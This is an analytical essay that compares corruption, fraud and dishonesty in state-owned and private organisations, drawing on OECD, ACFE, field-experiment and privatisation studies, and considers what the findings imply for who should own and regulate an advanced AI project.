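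Whether a bribe legally counts as foreign bribery can depend on who employs the recipient. Balt, a French medical device company, bribed a senior doctor so that his hospital would buy its products. According to Mondaq's *Global Anti-Corruption Insights* (Summer 2026), the US Department of Justice treated the doctor as a foreign official because he worked at a state-owned hospital. At a private hospital, the same payment would normally have been commercial bribery, and a study like the OECD's would not have included it.

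The other mistake is to forget that companies, or people acting for them, paid the bribes. Managers paid or authorised the bribe in 41% of cases, and the chief executive was involved in a further 12%, which the OECD took as evidence that bribery is not the work of rogue employees. These figures don't show that private companies are the corrupt ones either, because the OECD did not establish how many of the companies that paid were state-owned.

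The 80% figure for staff of state firms is uncertain even as a share of bribes to public officials. The OECD called it a very rough estimate. It had amounts for only 224 cases, totaling $3.1 billion, and a single scheme involved $1.4 billion. If all the money in that scheme went to staff of state firms, and the OECD counted it once, leaving it out would lower their share to about 64%.

The study also doesn't count honest dealings. State firms may attract large bribes because they award large contracts, whereas a customs officer has much less to offer in return for a bribe. In 57% of cases, the purpose of the bribe was to win a public contract. Where the OECD knew the size of both the bribe and the transaction, the bribe averaged 10.9% of the transaction's value. A national AI project would buy chips, buildings and electricity on a huge scale, so its purchasing staff would be obvious targets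 for bribery. But a private AI company places similar orders, and bribes to its buyers would mostly fall outside the foreign bribery laws.

### How enforcement shapes the record

The number of known cases depends heavily on American prosecutors. In the OECD's data, the United States had punished 128 schemes and Germany, in second place, only 26. Almost a third of the cases were discovered because the defendants reported themselves, which they have less reason to do if they don't expect prosecution.

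In February 2025 President Trump paused most enforcement of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act for 180 days, according to the winter edition of Mondaq's *Global Anti-Corruption Insights* (2026). In new guidelines on 9 June, the Justice Department effectively ended the pause and told prosecutors to concentrate on drug cartels, threats to national security, harm to American companies' competitiveness, and serious misconduct by identifiable people. Two companies settled cases that year and a third faced an indictment. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which enforces the law in civil cases, brought no new ones.

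Corporate cases remained rare in 2026. McBride, in *The State Of FCPA Enforcement*, found only one corporate enforcement action from that year on the department's list, last updated in July. That action was against Scoular, which had paid more than $400,000 through customs brokers to Mexican officials, who overlooked problems with its shipments. Scoular agreed to pay more than $10 million in penalties. The case fitted the new priorities because some of the bribe money had reached people linked to cartels, although Scoular's staff did not know about the connection. The department also declined to prosecute Balt, which had reported itself.

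Nephew (2026) argues in *A Year Later* that the pause, together with staff cuts and the reversal of sanctions, weakened American enforcement against corruption. But prosecutors still pursue individuals. Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for October 2026* (2026) reports that a former sales manager at an aircraft maintenance firm pleaded guilty that month to conspiring to bribe officials in Latin America.

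On 16 November 2026 the Justice Department announced its first case under the Foreign Extortion Prevention Act, according to WilmerHale's *DOJ Announces First Enforcement of the Foreign Extortion Prevention Act* (2026). The act targets foreign officials who demand or accept bribes, while the older Foreign Corrupt Practices Act targets those who pay them. If cases against officials become common while corporate cases stay rare, future records will contain more corrupt officials and fewer corrupt companies, which would make public bodies look worse by comparison even if nobody's behaviour had changed.

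### Asking people inside companies

Surveys can pick up misconduct that prosecutors never hear about. The OECD's 2018 *State-Owned Enterprises and Corruption* surveyed 347 board members, executives and other senior staff from 213 state-owned enterprises in 34 countries. Of the respondents, 42% reported corruption or other irregular practices in their company during the previous three years.

The 42% is not a rate of corruption, because "other irregular practices" is a broad term and the questionnaire's 24 risks included theft and breaches of data protection. The OECD compared it with a 2015 survey in which 33% of respondents from private, state and non-profit organisations had observed misconduct. It warned that the two results were not directly comparable, but still asked why state firms seemed more susceptible than private ones. The figures do not justify that question, because the two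 surveys asked about different things and the 33% includes some state bodies.

The results also depend on who answers. Heads of audit, compliance and legal departments reported problems more often (45%) than executive managers did (36%). The managers may have known less, or been less willing to admit what they knew. A fair comparison with private companies would ask people in the same jobs there the same questions. Counts of fraud by type of organisation come somewhat closer to that.

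In the survey, state firms with purely commercial aims were more likely to report problems than those that also had public policy goals. This complicates the case against state ownership, because we might expect the opposite if political goals were the main source of corruption. But the commercial firms may work in riskier industries, since reports were most common in sectors such as oil and gas, mining and energy.

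Transparency International's 2011 Bribe Payers Index focused on companies that pay bribes, whether to officials or to other companies. According to the OECD's 2014 study, more than 3,000 business executives rated 19 sectors on a scale from 0 (companies always bribe) to 10 (companies never bribe). Public works and construction scored worst, at 5.3, followed by utilities and property, at 6.1 each. The scores do not separate private firms from state-owned ones, but they suggest that AI developers of either kind should expect bribery risks when building data centres, which require both construction firms and electricity suppliers.

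## Comparing fraud and honesty in both sectors on one scale

The OECD could not fairly compare state firms with private ones because its two surveys asked about different things. Fraud examiners, who investigate theft and bribery inside organisations, offer a better comparison. Their professional association asks them the same questions about companies, governments and charities. Economists and psychologists have also given people in both sectors, or students choosing between the two sectors, the same chance to cheat.

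### Frauds that examiners investigated

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) surveys its members every two years. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. Each examiner described the largest case they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. A case counted only if someone had defrauded their own employer, the investigation was complete, and the examiner was reasonably sure who had done it.

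Theft or misuse of the employer's assets featured in 90% of cases. Corruption, which by ACFE's definition includes bribery, extortion and conflicts of interest, featured in 45%, and false financial statements in 6%. One case can involve all three.

| Victim | Share of cases | Median loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlisted private company | 44% | $120,000 | $1,419,000 |
| Listed company | 25% | $140,000 | $1,546,000 |
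| Government | 16% | $110,000 | $2,061,000 |
| Nonprofit | 10% | $69,000 | $474,000 |

ACFE uses "private company" only for companies whose shares are not publicly traded, which the table calls "unlisted". Its text gives their median loss as $140,000 in one place, but its chart and statistical table both give $120,000.

Governments had a slightly lower median loss than listed or unlisted companies, but the highest average loss, because their biggest frauds were so large. The costliest quarter of government cases each involved losses of at least $876,000, compared with $750,000 at listed companies and $601,000 at unlisted ones. For national governments, the figure was $1.5 million. ACFE thinks this is probably because national governments have more money and more complex operations, which could create more opportunities for fraud.

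With advanced AI, a rare enormous fraud would matter more than a typical one, so the averages are probably more relevant than the medians. But the averages are less reliable, because only 336 government cases had usable losses, 121 of them at national level. A few huge cases can shift an average based on so few cases, even though ACFE capped the most extreme losses.

A sector's share of cases depends on how many organizations it has as well as how prone they are to fraud. Companies of both kinds make up 69% of the cases and governments 16%, but this does not mean companies are four times as prone to fraud. Suppose a country has 10,000 companies and 1,000 public bodies, and examiners report 44 frauds at companies and 16 at public bodies. The reported rate would be 0.44% for companies and 1.6% for public bodies, more than three times as high.

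Next, suppose that companies discover only a tenth of their frauds while public bodies discover half. The companies would actually have had 440 frauds, a rate of 4.4%, and the public bodies 32, a rate of 3.2%, so companies look worse again. Counting frauds per employee could change the ratio once more, because a ministry may employ thousands of people and a shop only three. For the real cases, ACFE does not know how many organisations were at risk or how many frauds went undiscovered.

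The number of cases also depends on where the examiners work. Of the respondents, 59% were in-house examiners, each working for a single organisation. Banking and finance supplied 439 cases, more than any other industry, but ACFE warns that such counts do not necessarily mean fraud is more common there.

The same problem affects a figure that looks directly relevant to AI. Corruption featured in 64% of the 89 cases in the technology industry and 48% of the 217 in government and public administration. A gap that wide would be unlikely to arise by chance if the samples were random, but they are not. The percentages also describe the mix of frauds, not how many employees are corrupt. Government had more payroll fraud (15% of cases against 9%) and more theft of cash, and there may be fewer chances to steal cash at a technology company. If government agencies had 100 frauds for every 50 at technology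 companies of the same size, the agencies would have 48 cases of corruption and the companies 32.

A person's job may matter more than their industry. Across all employers, corruption featured in 83% of the cases involving purchasing staff but only 30% of those involving customer service staff.

ACFE's data have a clear advantage over prosecution records because they include frauds that employers dealt with privately. Organisations referred only 54% of the cases to law enforcement. Among those that did not refer a case, 35% gave fear of bad publicity as a reason.

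But the data cover fraud against an organisation, not fraud by it. They include a manager who takes a bribe to buy overpriced servers, because his employer is the victim. They leave out a company that lies to a safety regulator or a ministry that hides a failed test from the legislature.

### Frauds that nobody caught

The example above did not include the chance of detection. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates it for large American listed companies by studying what happened after an auditor collapsed. In late 2001 an accounting scandal broke at the energy company Enron and soon brought down its auditor, Arthur Andersen. About a fifth of large listed companies had used Andersen and now had to hire new auditors. The new auditors had strong reasons to look for anything Andersen had missed, and journalists and investors were looking too.

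Dyck and colleagues compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies. They counted frauds that had begun before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. If both groups had committed fraud equally often, and the extra scrutiny exposed all of it at the former Andersen clients, then:

share of fraud normally caught = rate of exposed fraud at other companies / rate of exposed fraud at former Andersen clients

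For example, if fraud came to light at 6% of the former Andersen clients and at 2% of the others, the share normally caught would be 2/6, or a third. The real data gave a best estimate of 33%, with a margin of error from 24% to 45%.

The second step is to scale up the known cases. In an average year between 1998 and 2005, about 3.4% of large listed companies were committing securities fraud (roughly, misleading their investors) that later came to light. Dividing 3.4% by 0.33 gives an estimate that about 10% were committing it, whether or not it came to light, with a margin of error from 7% to 14%.

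Dyck and colleagues found no sign that Andersen's clients were unusually dishonest, even though Enron was one of them. In the three years before the scandal, none of eight measures suggested more fraud among them than at other companies, and between 2004 and 2006, once the special attention had faded, their frauds came to light about as often as other companies' did. The estimate also assumes that scrutiny exposed every fraud at the former Andersen clients, which is surely too strong. If some stayed hidden, the normal rate of detection is lower than a third and fraud is more common than 10%. Most of the other methods Dyck and colleagues review give higher figures, generally between 10% and 18%.

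However, these are allegations. The companies settled out of court, so nobody proved intent. They settled partly because directors' and officers' insurance does not protect convicted executives. Dyck and colleagues also estimate that 41% of large companies misreported their accounts in a typical year, excluding simple clerical errors. They caution that much of this misreporting may have been inconsequential, so the 41% is not a rate of serious fraud.

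Unlike ACFE's cases, the 10% figure concerns managers who mislead shareholders, sometimes to conceal harm to other people. In an earlier dataset that Dyck and colleagues draw on, 35% of the violations were failures to tell investors about some other lawbreaking. Sotheby's, for instance, had not disclosed that its revenue depended on fixing prices with its rival auction house Christie's.

The 10% figure for companies includes an estimate of hidden fraud, while a count of convicted officials does not, so comparing the two cannot show that companies are worse. A public body also has no shareholders to mislead, so the nearest equivalent would be an agency that deceives the legislature about its costs or results. To measure such deception in the same way, researchers would need an event that suddenly exposed some agencies, but not others, to intense scrutiny.

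The detection rate may be more useful for AI than the 10% figure. Large listed companies have outside auditors, financial analysts, and shareholders ready to sue, yet in normal times all of these together missed about two thirds of the fraud. The data are old, and Dyck and colleagues cannot tell whether the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which tightened the rules on company accounts in 2002, has helped. A secret government project would have no analysts or shareholders, so to catch most fraud, its auditors would have to detect much more on their own than all of these groups did together.

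### Returning lost wallets

Fraud figures depend on people's opportunities and their chances of being caught as well as their honesty. A field experiment can hold the opportunity constant. In *Civic honesty around the globe*, Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues handed in 17,303 "lost" wallets in 355 cities across 40 countries. The wallets went to employees at the counters of banks, theatres or museums, post offices, hotels, and public offices such as police stations and courts. A research assistant told the employee he had found the wallet in the street, and left in a hurry. Each wallet was a transparent case containing a key, a shopping list and business cards with the owner's name and email address. Some also contained local currency worth $13.45. The researchers waited up to 100 days to see whether the employee would write to the owner.

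Employees reported 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with money. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland, some wallets held $94.15, and the reporting rate rose from 46% with no money to 61% with the smaller sum and 72% with the larger. Few people expected this. On average, 279 leading economists predicted that Americans would return wallets with the larger sum slightly less often than those with no money.

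Fear of punishment does not seem to explain the result, since security cameras and witnesses made no meaningful difference. The employees also did not keep the cash and return the rest, as the wallets that the researchers collected still held over 98% of the money. Cohn and colleagues think that keeping more money makes people feel more like thieves. In surveys, respondents agreed that failing to return a wallet would feel more like stealing if it held more cash. Concern for the owner played a part too, since employees were 9 percentage points more likely to report a wallet if it contained a key, which was valuable only to the owner.

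In the Becker-Stigler model of bribery, this means that a person's aversion to dishonesty can grow with the temptation instead of staying fixed. A $94 bribe might be harder to accept than a $13 one, but the same may not be true of a million-dollar bribe.

Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Tepe and Yair used an extended version of the wallet data, which covered counters in both sectors, to compare the honesty of public and private employees. *Public-Sector Honesty and Corruption* (2022) reports no overall difference between the two groups across the 40 countries.

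That average hides differences in opposite directions. Public employees were more honest than private ones in Sweden and the United Kingdom and less honest in Italy, while Germany and Israel showed no significant difference. The sector may therefore matter in some countries, but a general claim about the honesty of public or private employees will be wrong in many.

Differences between countries were much larger, with the share of wallets that employees reported ranging from 14% to 76%. According to *Public-Sector Honesty and Corruption*, the honesty of a country's public employees also predicts its level of corruption, even after accounting for incentives. If front-desk honesty is any guide, the country where an AI project is based may matter more than whether the state or a company owns it.

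### Honest and dishonest applicants

Wallet experiments test people who already have their jobs, while dice games can show which jobs honest and dishonest people want. For *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service* (2018), Barfort, Harmon and colleagues asked students of law, economics and political science at the University of Copenhagen to guess a series of dice rolls for money. The students reported each guess only after seeing the roll, so no single lie could be proved. But an honest player guesses right about one time in six, so a much higher success rate over many rolls indicates cheating.

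By this measure, 14% to 17% of the Danish students hardly cheated at all and 17% to 23% cheated almost every time. Those who put public administration among their two favourite careers cheated 10 percentage points less than the rest.

In India, by contrast, Hanna and Wang (2017), in *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, found that students who cheated were more likely to want government jobs. According to IEA's *Dishonest students prefer government careers*, a short account from a British think tank, 669 students in Bangalore rolled a die 42 times in private and were paid more for reporting higher totals. An honest student would score 147 on average, but 34% of the students reported totals that an honest student would reach less than 1% of the time. The effect on career choice was modest, at 6.3% according to The College Fix's *Students who cheat more likely to want government jobs,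 study finds*.

The evidence is mixed on whether clean governments attract honest people and corrupt governments attract dishonest ones. Denmark and India fit this pattern, which one would expect from Olken and Pande's argument about recruitment. But Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues point out that in Russia, as in Denmark, students who wanted public jobs were more honest than those who preferred private ones. Barfort and colleagues also cite an Indonesian study that found no link between bribery in a game and a preference for public work. The direction of causation is unclear too, since corruption could attract dishonest applicants or result from hiring them.

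Pay may be part of the explanation. Danish public jobs pay relatively little, and the students who cheated more also cared more about their future wages. Barfort and colleagues asked the students to choose between public and private jobs at various hypothetical wages, and found that higher public pay would attract more of the dishonest ones. Accounting for how generous the students were and how much they cared about pay reduced the link between honesty and a preference for public service by 30%.

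This complicates the case for high salaries as a deterrent to bribery. In Denmark, higher pay would also attract less honest applicants. Both effects could occur at once, and which is stronger may depend on how closely staff are monitored. A national AI project that matched company salaries to recruit engineers would face this problem, as companies that pay those salaries already do.

Cheating at dice may not be the same as corruption, either. Gans-Morse (2022) studied 1,870 students at three universities in Russia and Ukraine. Those more motivated to serve the public were much less inclined to corruption, but the link between that motivation and plain dishonesty was less clear. Gans-Morse concluded that corruption and dishonesty are related but fundamentally different. But Hanna and Wang found that cheating on their dice task predicted corrupt behaviour by actual civil servants. They also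 found that hiring only the most able applicants would not make recruits more honest on average.

### Reminding civil servants of their profession

Even if both sectors recruited equally honest people, working for the state might make them more honest. Employees in the two sectors differ in too many other ways for a comparison between them to settle this, so Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues ran experiments on 2,827 public employees in Germany, Israel, Italy, Sweden and the United Kingdom. They asked a randomly chosen half about their work in the public sector, to bring that side of their identity to mind, and asked the others about where they lived and what they did in their spare time. If the culture of public service encourages honesty, the employees reminded of their work should have cheated less.

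Public employees in the first four countries played 12 rounds of a guessing game similar to the Danish one, winning one euro, or about the same in local currency, for each correct guess. Honest players would win two rounds on average, but these employees claimed almost six, roughly what we would expect if they had lied about 40% of their wrong guesses.

The reminder made almost no difference to this. In a further test, not planned in advance, the researchers ruled out an effect of more than about a quarter of a guess. It also didn't matter whether the country's public employees had looked more honest than private ones in the wallet experiment, as in Sweden, or less honest, as in Italy. The reminder did lead participants to describe themselves as more committed to public service, but it doesn't seem to have changed their behavior.

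The British experiment tested cheating in pairs. One player rolled a die in private and reported the number, then the other did the same. If the numbers matched, both could earn that number in pounds, so a pair did best if both claimed a six. Pairs who got the reminder did not report more matches, but they reported higher numbers, which suggests more cheating. The researchers had expected the opposite. The effect was moderate for the first player and barely significant for the second, so the experiment should be repeated before anyone relies on the result.

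These trials show that thinking about public service did not make civil servants more honest. They do not show that civil servants are as dishonest as company staff, because none of them compared public employees with private ones. Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which bankers cheated more after being reminded of their profession in a similar way. That is some evidence against banks, but banking is only one industry, and the effect might be absent or reversed in an AI company.

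### From front desks to the top

The people in these experiments had little to gain. The largest wallet contained $94, and a civil servant who lied in every round of the guessing game would have made 12 euros. Cohn and colleagues found that people were more reluctant to keep the money as the sum grew, apparently because they did not want to feel like thieves. But a minister who uses an AI system to stay in office, or an executive who uses one to escape regulation, may not feel he is stealing from anyone, particularly if he believes his rivals would do worse. The wallet and dice experiments can't show how such people would behave.

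The Danish students are a better sample of future leaders than hotel receptionists are. All of Denmark's deputy secretaries, who are among its most senior officials, had degrees in the three subjects whose students Barfort and colleagues tested, as did about 40% of its members of parliament. But only a few graduates reach such posts. Colleagues, party members or voters choose among them over decades, and may reward ambition or loyalty more than honesty. Company boards may do the same when they appoint executives. None of the experiments followed anyone through this selection.

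The fraud examiners' data on owners and executives does not separate companies from governments. Owners and executives committed only 16% of the frauds, but their median fraud cost $475,000, compared with $50,000 for ordinary employees. Their frauds lasted a median of 23 months before discovery, compared with eight months for employees. Once exposed, 52% of owners and executives lost their jobs, compared with 75% of employees, and 12% received no punishment from the organisation, compared with 2% of employees.

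These differences could arise even if leaders are as honest as their staff. A leader controls more money, can overrule the people who check it, and often has no superior willing to dismiss him. In the terms of the Becker-Stigler model, he is less likely to be caught and loses less if he is, so he might give in to a temptation that an equally honest clerk would resist. When ACFE asked examiners for the main weakness that made each fraud possible, they named a poor example set by the leadership in 20% of the cases involving owners and executives, compared with 7% of all cases.

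Leaders also seldom act alone. According to ACFE, frauds by three or more people cost a median of $324,000, almost six times the median for frauds by one person. Someone who wanted to misuse an advanced AI system would probably need help from engineers, security staff and lawyers. This offers some protection, because each of them could refuse or report him. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds that ACFE recorded, and more than half of those tips came from employees. Both companies and governments can decide, before they build the system, how many people would have to agree and whether those people could safely speak to someone outside.

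## Using cases where ownership differs or changes

Wallet and dice experiments test individuals, but the choice of owner concerns whole organisations. National averages cannot isolate the effect of ownership, because a country with many state firms may also be poorer or have weaker courts. Better evidence comes from comparing organisations that do the same work under the same rules, such as a city-owned and a company-owned hospital in the same state, or from following one organisation before and after a sale.

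Even these comparisons can mislead. Governments often keep the hard cases, so a public hospital may have a worse record because it treats patients whom the private one turns away. Governments also do not choose at random which firms to sell. *Unreliable Electricity in Developing Countries* (Berha and Khemani, 2026) studied 190 electricity utilities in 93 developing countries between 2012 and 2023. Private utilities had fewer and shorter power cuts, lost less electricity and had lower costs. But richer countries were more likely to have private utilities, and once the study adjusted for income and region, only the advantage in reliability was still clear. Even that may not be due to ownership, since private utilities in poor countries might get electricity first when it runs short. None of the utilities changed owners during the period, so the study cannot show how a sale would have affected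 them.

### Breaches of clean air and water law

Konisky and Teodoro's *When Governments Regulate Governments* compares public and private facilities under the US Clean Air Act and Safe Drinking Water Act. The air data cover 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011. The water data cover 4,277 utilities, each serving at least 10,000 people, from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned 11% of the power plants, 18% of the hospitals and 89% of the water utilities.

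The study estimated the difference between public and private facilities that were alike in size, past violations, state, year, and the income, poverty and unemployment of the surrounding county. For water utilities, it also accounted for the water source.

| Outcome | Public facilities compared with private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking any air rule | 9% more likely | Yes |
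| High-priority air violation | 20% more likely | Yes |
| Water violations that threaten health | 14% more | Yes |
| Water testing and reporting violations | 29% more | Yes |
| Any punishment for an air violation | 1% less likely | No |
| Fine for an air violation | 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal action over a water violation | 3% less likely | No |

Some of these gaps are small in absolute terms. About 11% of the power plants and hospitals were breaking an air rule in a typical year, and public ownership added roughly one percentage point. The 20% difference in fines is about five percentage points. The water utilities averaged 0.69 testing and reporting violations a year, such as missed samples and late reports, and public ownership added 0.18. Konisky and Teodoro consider these violations a better sign of how well a utility is run than health violations, since a polluted river can cause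 a health violation under any owner.

The evidence that public bodies break the rules more often is stronger than the evidence that regulators are more lenient with them, because only one of the three differences in punishment is statistically significant. The result for air rules also depends on comparing similar types of facility. When Konisky and Teodoro included every type, public facilities still looked worse, but the difference could have been due to chance. An earlier study by Wallsten and Kosec concluded that ownership made little difference to water violations, although Konisky and Teodoro argue that its detailed results broadly agree with theirs.

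Most of these violations could happen without corruption. For example, a town may break the law because it put off buying a new filter when voters objected to higher water bills. The study therefore provides evidence about how often organisations harm outsiders and how well they resist their overseers, but little about how often insiders steal. According to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations*, Konisky also cautioned that the findings are not a simple argument for privatisation, which can reduce accountability and lead to overspending on infrastructure. Governments could instead give public agencies stronger incentives and more help to comply.

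### Regulating a state-run AI project

Konisky and Teodoro explain the pattern by comparing how hard it is for each kind of owner to obey the rule. A company can often pass the cost of new equipment on to its customers. A public manager may need politicians to approve higher charges or a bigger budget, which makes obeying the rule politically difficult as well as expensive.

A public body also has less to lose by disobeying. A regulator can fine a company and, in an extreme case, take away its licence and expect a competitor to replace it. If the regulator fines a city's water utility, the public it is supposed to protect pays, and it can hardly shut off the city's only water supply. Officials may sympathise with fellow public servants, and a public body often has political allies who can get a penalty overturned. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power producer, lost a series of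 rulings over the environmental effects of its Tellico Dam, then won an exemption through legislation. Konisky and Teodoro did not measure these motives directly, so their results fit their explanation but do not prove it.

A national AI project would have all these advantages. A fine would move money from one government account to another. If ministers believed that a rival country was close behind, a regulator who ordered the project to stop would probably lose the argument, and the project could ask the legislature for an exemption on national security grounds. Secrecy would also make violations easier to hide.

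Such a project would therefore need a regulator that does not rely on fines. It could have the power to withhold permission for a new system, penalise the responsible managers personally, and report violations straight to the legislature. It should not answer to the ministry that runs the project.

Power plants and water utilities are an imperfect guide to how large the problem would be. Local governments owned 87% of the public power plants and about 95% of the public water utilities, and a regulator can probably overrule a town more easily than a national security programme. But a private AI company could also become too important to punish. If the armed forces depended on one company's system, a threat to close that company would be no more credible than a threat to close the city waterworks. The advantage of regulating a private company depends on another company being ready to take over.

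### State firms where corruption is low

How state-owned firms compare with private ones depends on the country. *Governance and State-Owned Enterprises* (Baum, Hackney and colleagues, 2019), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) study using data on individual firms from many countries, found that state-owned enterprises in core sectors performed as well as private firms where corruption was low. It also found that governance reforms at state firms brought significant gains. Daily Maverick's *Corruption drives up SOEs’ labour costs, IMF study finds* reports that labour costs were part of the explanation, which fits Shleifer and Vishny's account of politicians who make firms hire people they do not need.

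Good performance is not the same as honesty, and a country with little corruption probably has other advantages, such as better courts and better-trained managers. But the result makes it hard to argue that state ownership is inefficient everywhere. Berha and Khemani found a similar pattern among electricity utilities. The gap in reliability between private and public owners seemed to narrow as control of corruption improved, although their estimate was too imprecise to confirm this.

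*Do Infrastructure Reforms Reduce the Effect of Corruption?* (Wren-Lewis 2013), a World Bank study, covers 153 electricity distributors in 18 Latin American and Caribbean countries between 1995 and 2007. Of these, 53 changed ownership, all but three from public to private, which let Wren-Lewis follow firms through a change of owner. He estimated how many workers each firm employed for a given number of customers and amount of electricity sold, and how this varied with expert ratings of national corruption.

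Firms employed more people for the same output when corruption was higher. The strength of the link depended on the owner and the regulator:

effect of corruption on staffing = 0.21 − 0.084P − 0.14R

P is 1 if the firm is private and 0 if it is public. R is 1 if an independent agency regulates the firm and 0 otherwise. The effect is the change in the logarithm of staff numbers for each one-point rise on the corruption scale. A one-standard-deviation rise in corruption (0.82 points) was associated with about 19% more staff at a public firm without an independent regulator. The increase would be about 11% at a private firm without one and about 6% at a public firm with one.

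Wren-Lewis measured surplus workers, so his result does not show that private ownership removed 40% of the corruption. In his model, a private firm gets just as much money from corrupt deals as a public one, but its owners take more of that money as profit, where a public firm would spend it on jobs. Customers and taxpayers gain nothing directly from this change. An independent regulator can help them because it can block the corrupt deal itself.

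The result for regulators is also more reliable than the one for private ownership. It held when Wren-Lewis replaced the experts' ratings with a survey of firms or with audits of Brazilian municipalities, while the ownership result lost statistical significance in both tests. Firms with a well-governed regulator employed about 25% fewer people than firms with a badly governed one. For AI, this suggests that making a regulator independent of ministers could matter at least as much as deciding who owns the developer.

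### Bribes for a telephone line

Surplus staff are only an indirect sign of corruption. *Privatization, Competition and Corruption* (Clarke and Xu, 2002) examines bribes themselves, using a 1999 survey of about 2,000 firms in 21 formerly communist economies. The survey asked managers whether firms like theirs had to make unofficial payments to get or keep an electricity or telephone connection. Unlike the foreign bribery records, these answers include bribes to staff at both public and private utilities.

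After allowing for differences between the countries, such as income, democracy and economic growth, an average firm was 15.1 percentage points less likely to report bribes where the fixed-line telephone company was private. It was 12.4 points less likely to do so where electricity distribution was privatised. Clarke and Xu suggest that private owners have more reason to stop the bribery because they keep the company's profits. The public owns a state utility, but each citizen has little to gain from watching its staff.

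Factors other than ownership also affected bribery. Bribes were less common in countries with more telephone lines, where fewer people had to wait for one. Going from two mobile operators to three lowered the probability of bribery by 5.1 percentage points, because customers could go elsewhere. Newly founded private firms and firms behind on their utility bills were more likely to pay bribes, apparently because they were easier to threaten.

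Something similar could happen with advanced AI if chips were scarce and customers had to wait for the best systems. Staff who allocated access could sell places in the queue, though a private employer might watch them more closely than a ministry would. Building more capacity and keeping a competitor in business would also reduce the temptation.

The survey was done in a single year, so it compares countries that had privatised with countries that had not, and these may have differed in ways Clarke and Xu could not measure. It also covers only small bribes to a utility's staff. A private owner who fires technicians for taking bribes may still bribe a minister to allow higher prices.

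### How the bill moves from taxpayers to customers

In *Privatization and Corruption*, Martimort and Straub (2006) explain how small-scale corruption could fall after privatisation while corruption at the top increases. They assume that a government can subsidise a public firm from the treasury but not a private one, which must cover its costs from its sales. They also assume that the firm knows its costs, an official may discover them, and the public does not know them.

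Suppose a water company can supply a household for $60 a year, but the public believes it might need $75. If the company is public, a corrupt official can hide the true cost and let it collect an unnecessary $15 subsidy per household from taxpayers. If the company is private, he can set the price at $75 instead of $60, and households pay the difference. Either way, the company and the official have $15 per household to share.

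The official will lose some of a bribe's value to the effort of hiding it or an uneasy conscience. If he can enjoy only 60% of a bribe of up to $15 per household, he gains at most $9, and a reward of more than $9 for reporting the true cost would keep him honest. Other officials might enjoy almost all of the $15. Deterring all of them would be so expensive that, in the model, the best policy always allows some corruption.

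The private company has a stronger reason to invest in cutting costs, since the treasury will not rescue it. But the ban on subsidies that encourages this investment also makes the price matter more to the company, which in some cases makes a corrupt bargain over the price more likely. Privatisation can therefore both improve a service and increase corruption.

Martimort and Straub thought this could explain a puzzle in Latin America. Most studies had found that privatised firms there performed better, yet in 2003 more than two thirds of people in the 17 countries surveyed disagreed that privatisation had benefited their country. In Argentina the share who disagreed rose from under 50% in 1998 to 83% in 2003. But public anger is weak evidence of corruption. Prices rose after about half of the privatisations, many workers lost their jobs, and Argentina's economy collapsed between the two surveys.

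### Privatisation under IMF pressure

The largest study of privatisation and corruption reached the least favourable result. *Bad governance* (Reinsberg, Stubbs and colleagues, 2020) examined 141 developing countries between 1982 and 2014, though missing data reduced the number to at most 99 in the main calculations. The IMF lends to governments in financial trouble on conditions that may include selling state-owned enterprises. Reinsberg and colleagues counted the binding privatisation conditions in each programme and checked how the country's corruption rating changed in later years.

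Corrupt governments may need more loans or attract stricter terms, so comparing countries with many conditions to countries with few would not isolate the effect of the conditions. Reinsberg and colleagues therefore compared each country with itself over time, modelled separately which countries borrowed from the IMF, and looked for changes in the number of conditions that were unrelated to the country's own behaviour.

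They found such changes in the IMF's workload. When the IMF lends to many countries at once, its money is stretched, and it tends to demand more conditions from each borrower as a safeguard. They therefore predicted the number of conditions from:

a country's average number of conditions × the number of countries in IMF programmes that year

Suppose one country averages four privatisation conditions and another averages one. If the number of borrowing countries rises from 40 to 60, the product of that number and the country's average rises from 160 to 240 for the first country and from 40 to 60 for the second. The test is whether corruption then worsens more in the first country. If it does, and nothing else about a year with many borrowers would worsen corruption more there, the extra conditions are the likely cause.

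From the second year onwards, each additional privatisation condition lowered a country's score by at least 0.31 points on a scale from 0 (most corrupt) to 6. In the study's data, this is comparable to the effect of a democracy turning into a full autocracy. Conditions in other areas, such as taxes and trade, had no consistent effect.

Reinsberg and colleagues think privatisation causes harm in two stages. During the sale, managers who know what a firm is worth can falsify its records and buy it cheaply, or bidders can bribe the officials in charge. Afterwards, people who acquired assets corruptly have a reason to keep the courts and the police weak. In Russia's "loans for shares" programme, businessmen acquired stakes in state companies for less than they were worth and helped finance the Kremlin's election campaign.

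The study has several weaknesses. Most of its measures are perceptions of corruption, and a scandalous sale may change opinions more than behaviour. The main result is only weakly significant, although it became firmer when Reinsberg and colleagues left out conditions that the IMF had waived. They counted conditions rather than completed sales, so their data include governments that promised to sell a firm but never did. When they accounted for military spending, the effect of privatisation was no longer significant. They suggest that the proceeds of privatisation may have gone to the military, which would fit their argument, but this is a guess.

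The method also depends on an assumption that nobody can fully test. The IMF is busiest during international crises, and a crisis may do the most harm to the fragile countries that usually receive many conditions. In that case, the crisis rather than the privatisation could have made corruption worse. Even if the result is right, it comes from governments that sold under pressure, often with weak courts and regulators. A rich country that sold a company slowly and openly might do much better.

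### The owner and the transfer

The findings of Reinsberg and colleagues and those of Clarke and Xu can both be right, although they seem to conflict. Clarke and Xu compared how utilities behave under different owners. Reinsberg and colleagues studied what happens to a country when its government has to hand over firms, and their ratings of public officials don't measure whether the firms became more honest. A company may be better run under its new owner even though the sale was corrupt.

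Suppose a state telephone company loses $10 million a year to bribery and theft, and a private owner would cut this to $6 million. Officials sell the company, which is worth $500 million, to a friend for $400 million. The savings of $4 million a year would take 25 years to equal the $100 million lost in the sale, and they would go to the friend. If he also spends money on weakening the courts so that nobody can challenge his purchase, the country may never recover the loss.

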